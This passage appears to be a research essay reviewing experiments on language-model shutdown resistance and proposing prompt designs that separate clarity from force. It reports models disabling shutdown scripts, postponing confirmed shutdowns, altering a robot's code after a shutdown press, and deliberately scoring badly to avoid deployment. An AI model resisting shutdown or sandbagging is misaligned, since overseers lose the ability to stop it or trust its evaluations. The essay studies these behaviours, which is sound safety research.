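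Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey a shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Some of the conflicts between system and user instructions showed the same pattern. Moving the instruction does not affect how clearly it describes the required action, but it may change how much authority the model gives it.

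### Google DeepMind's reply

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes similar experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its measure of compliance was stricter than Palisade's because Gemini had to run the next command immediately after the warning. Saving its work or looking at a file first counted as a failure. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs.

| What the researchers told Gemini beforehand | Complied |
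|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence, and it should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, its reasoning included the claim that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these failures, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. This is evidence that Gemini misread the task, although a model already inclined to finish could produce the same reasoning as a justification. Knowing how often this suspicion appeared in runs where Gemini complied would help, because if it was just as common there, it probably did not cause the failures.

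Gemini sometimes issued no command at all, mistakenly treating this as the way to accept the shutdown, so in the last step the researchers also told it to keep running the command. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may have come from correcting this mistake about how to comply, rather than from clarifying which task comes first.

The same prompts eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, an independent replication, tested them on o4-mini in Palisade's environment, using Palisade's measure of sabotage. Resistance fell from about 15% to zero in 100 runs, which makes a true rate above 3% unlikely. Palisade had reported 23.4% for the original condition, in which the system prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". The replication changed the system prompt, the user's message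 and the framing of the questions together, so it does not show which change mattered.

When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. The two teams' results therefore differ at least partly because of wording. This makes it hard to draw a conclusion from a single successful clarification, since the prompt may have supplied missing information or simply given the instruction more forcefully.

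Thorstad thinks the evidence is too weak to predict that models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The experiments covered one harmless task, most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer prompts removed it in other models. These are good reasons not to generalise, but they do not explain why Grok 4 resisted. Thorstad also treats the replacement story as a second successful clarification because it gave models a reason for the shutdown. But Google DeepMind had added the story to a prompt that already gave shutdown priority, so the result shows only that the story did not bring resistance back, not that it would have reduced resistance on its own.

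### Later models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on recorded programming sessions. It inserted a stop request partway through each session and observed what the model did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the average failure rate was 0.8% on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The next table compares the Terminal-Bench results with those from a smaller run without the signature check.

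| Model | Failed to stop, with check | Failed to stop, without check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

Some of the failures to stop in runs without a sender check may have been reasonable caution, because an agent that stops for any text it finds is easy to sabotage. When Biyani and colleagues hid a stop request in files and query results, where the agent should have ignored it, Fable 5 stopped in only 1 of 32 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 26. The runs with the check also added a line at the end of each request calling it a signed operator directive, so it is unclear how much of Fable 5's improvement came from being able to verify the sender and how much from that line.

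Comparing the reasons given for stopping is more informative. Without the check, models on Terminal-Bench ignored 31.1% of stop requests that mentioned a nearly exhausted token budget, compared with 3.1% of those from a human overseer. Both requests ended with almost the same order to stop immediately, so the force of that order cannot explain the tenfold difference. The overseer's request carried more authority, but models also misread the budget warning. Kimi K3 responded to one warning by writing that it had to apply its fix quickly "before running out of budget", as if the order to stop were a deadline.

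Doubts about the sender can't explain every failure. In recorded sessions with real developers, 60.8% of failures came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it, saying its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". This fits the suppressed-desire account, because the model understood the request and gave a reason for not stopping. But some failures were mistakes with the commands. In 18.5% of the developer-session failures that Biyani and colleagues classified by reason, the model accepted the request to stop but used the command for postponing it.

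### Surviving or finishing

If a model still resists shutdown after a clear instruction, a simple misreading becomes less likely, but a drive to finish the task is enough to explain why it disables the shutdown script, without any desire to survive. To distinguish between these two motives, Google DeepMind asked models to shut down after they had submitted their answers, when a model that valued its own survival would still have had just as much reason to resist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied every time.

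The replacement story is weaker evidence. Google DeepMind tested it only with instructions that had already eliminated resistance, so the test could have missed a slight preference for survival. Palisade's first tests, in 2025, used less effective instructions, and resistance rose in all the models tested when the prompt warned that the model would never run again. The warning may have increased a desire to survive, or made the situation look more like fiction.

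A model's drive to finish a task might grow stronger as the end approaches. In Biyani and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, failures to stop rose from 0.3% near the start of the recorded work to 1.2% near the end, and nearly finished work appeared more often among the models' stated reasons for continuing. But on Terminal-Bench, failures peaked around the middle and then fell, so the pattern does not hold on both benchmarks.

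Palisade Research also reproduced the conflict with a robot dog in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* A language model controlled the dog as it patrolled a room, and sometimes changed the code after seeing a person press the shutdown button. The model resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicitly instructing it to allow shutdown reduced resistance in simulation but did not eliminate it. Because a shutdown would also have ended the patrol, the model could have been protecting the task, itself or both.

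### Clarity without force

Telling the model that shutdown takes priority resolves a conflict between instructions, but it also puts pressure on the model to comply. If the model then allows shutdown, it could earlier have either misread the task or understood it and failed to act on it. The hint about scripted answers leaves the same ambiguity. A gradual fall in resistance as the wording becomes more explicit does not settle the question either, because the model could be growing more certain of what the user wants, or the instruction could be having more influence relative to the model's drive to finish the task.

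*Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) finds that models overwhelmingly classify sentences containing words such as "must" as obligations, including everyday sentences that need not express one. "You MUST allow the shutdown" may therefore change which instruction a model interprets as binding, as well as add pressure to comply.

The opposite problem affects an experiment in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), in which twelve models had to choose a supplier when the cheapest ones lacked an environmental certificate. Gemini 3 Flash always chose a certified supplier when told that a regulation required it, but did so only 40% of the time when told just that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases. The paper describes the two wordings as having the same content, but the weaker one leaves out what the regulation requires. The lower rate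 may reflect that missing information more than the lack of a command.

Experimenters can clarify a task without ordering the desired behaviour. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh (2026) studied a test in which DeepSeek R1 read that a high arithmetic score would prevent its deployment. R1 scored badly in about 60% of runs. The prompt also said that the developers wanted to see whether they could deploy the model, which R1 often took as a request to fail. Kroiz and Singh removed that phrase, lengthened the documentation and marked the passage about consequences as not meant for models. The rate of bad scores fell to 6.5% and 4.2% in two versions of this change, neither of which told R1 to do its best.

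Marking the consequences as irrelevant may have changed R1's understanding, but it could also have weakened any motive to avoid them. In the discussion of the companion post, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues' *Why did my model do that?* (2026), a critic argues that some change to a prompt can almost always make bad behaviour disappear. The critic also reports that o3, which stopped underperforming after the same changes, had underperformed in other tests without the ambiguous phrase. A model may therefore have a motive that appears in other prompts even if a clarification stops the behaviour in one.

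### A set of prompts

For shutdown, researchers could vary clarity and force separately. Every prompt would ask the model to solve the problems, and to run the next command if a message announces that this will shut down the machine. Including the command removes confusion about how to comply. The researchers would then add one of these combinations:

| | No added force | Force on the whole message | Force on shutdown |
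|---|---|---|---|
| Priority not stated | Nothing | "You MUST follow these instructions." | "You MUST allow the shutdown." |
| Priority stated | "The shutdown instruction applies even if problems remain." | Both the priority sentence and "You MUST follow these instructions." | Both the priority sentence and "You MUST allow the shutdown." |

Emphasizing the whole message does not indicate whether the problems or the shutdown takes priority, because the emphasis applies equally to both, but emphasizing only the shutdown instruction might. All six prompts should put the instructions in the same place and offer the same commands. One control would add an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and another would add an emphatic demand about something else, such as "You MUST give whole numbers."

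Suppose the model resists in 70% of trials with nothing added to its instructions. If it was unsure which instruction took priority, the priority sentence alone should remove most of the resistance. If it already knew, that sentence might leave the rate at 65%, while adding force to the shutdown instruction might reduce it to 10%. In that case, the added force is very unlikely to have worked by clarifying the priority, because stating the priority had made little difference. If the added force helps only when the priority sentence is missing, it probably worked by clarifying the priority.

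The experiment should also include messages that announce the shutdown of a different machine, after which the model should carry on. Otherwise, a prompt that makes the model stop for any message would look like a success. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured a similar difference in refusals. Let H be the share of cases where a model stops when it should, and F the share where it stops when it should not. Then

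d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the model's behaviour distinguishes better between the two cases, and a lower c means the model is more likely to stop in either case.

| Prompt | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .50 | .05 | 1.64 | .82 |
| Revision A | .84 | .05 | 2.64 | .33 |
| Revision B | .84 | .26 | 1.64 | −.18 |

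In this invented example, the model stops equally often under both revisions when it should stop, but revision B achieves this only by making the model more likely to stop for any message. Gupta and Tanwisuth similarly found that more explicit safety instructions made 13 models more likely to refuse, but did not reliably help them tell unsafe requests from safe ones. The most explicit prompts in that study also included a default for uncertain cases, such as refusing when unsure, so they differed in more than clarity.

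Revision A would still fit both accounts, because the model may have recognised the right messages all along and begun to act on them more often. Researchers can test this by copying the conversation at the shutdown message and asking in the copy which instruction applies now. If the model answers "shutdown" equally often under the original prompt and revision A, the revision probably made it more likely to comply. If it gives that answer much more often under revision A, a clearer understanding of the task is the better explanation.
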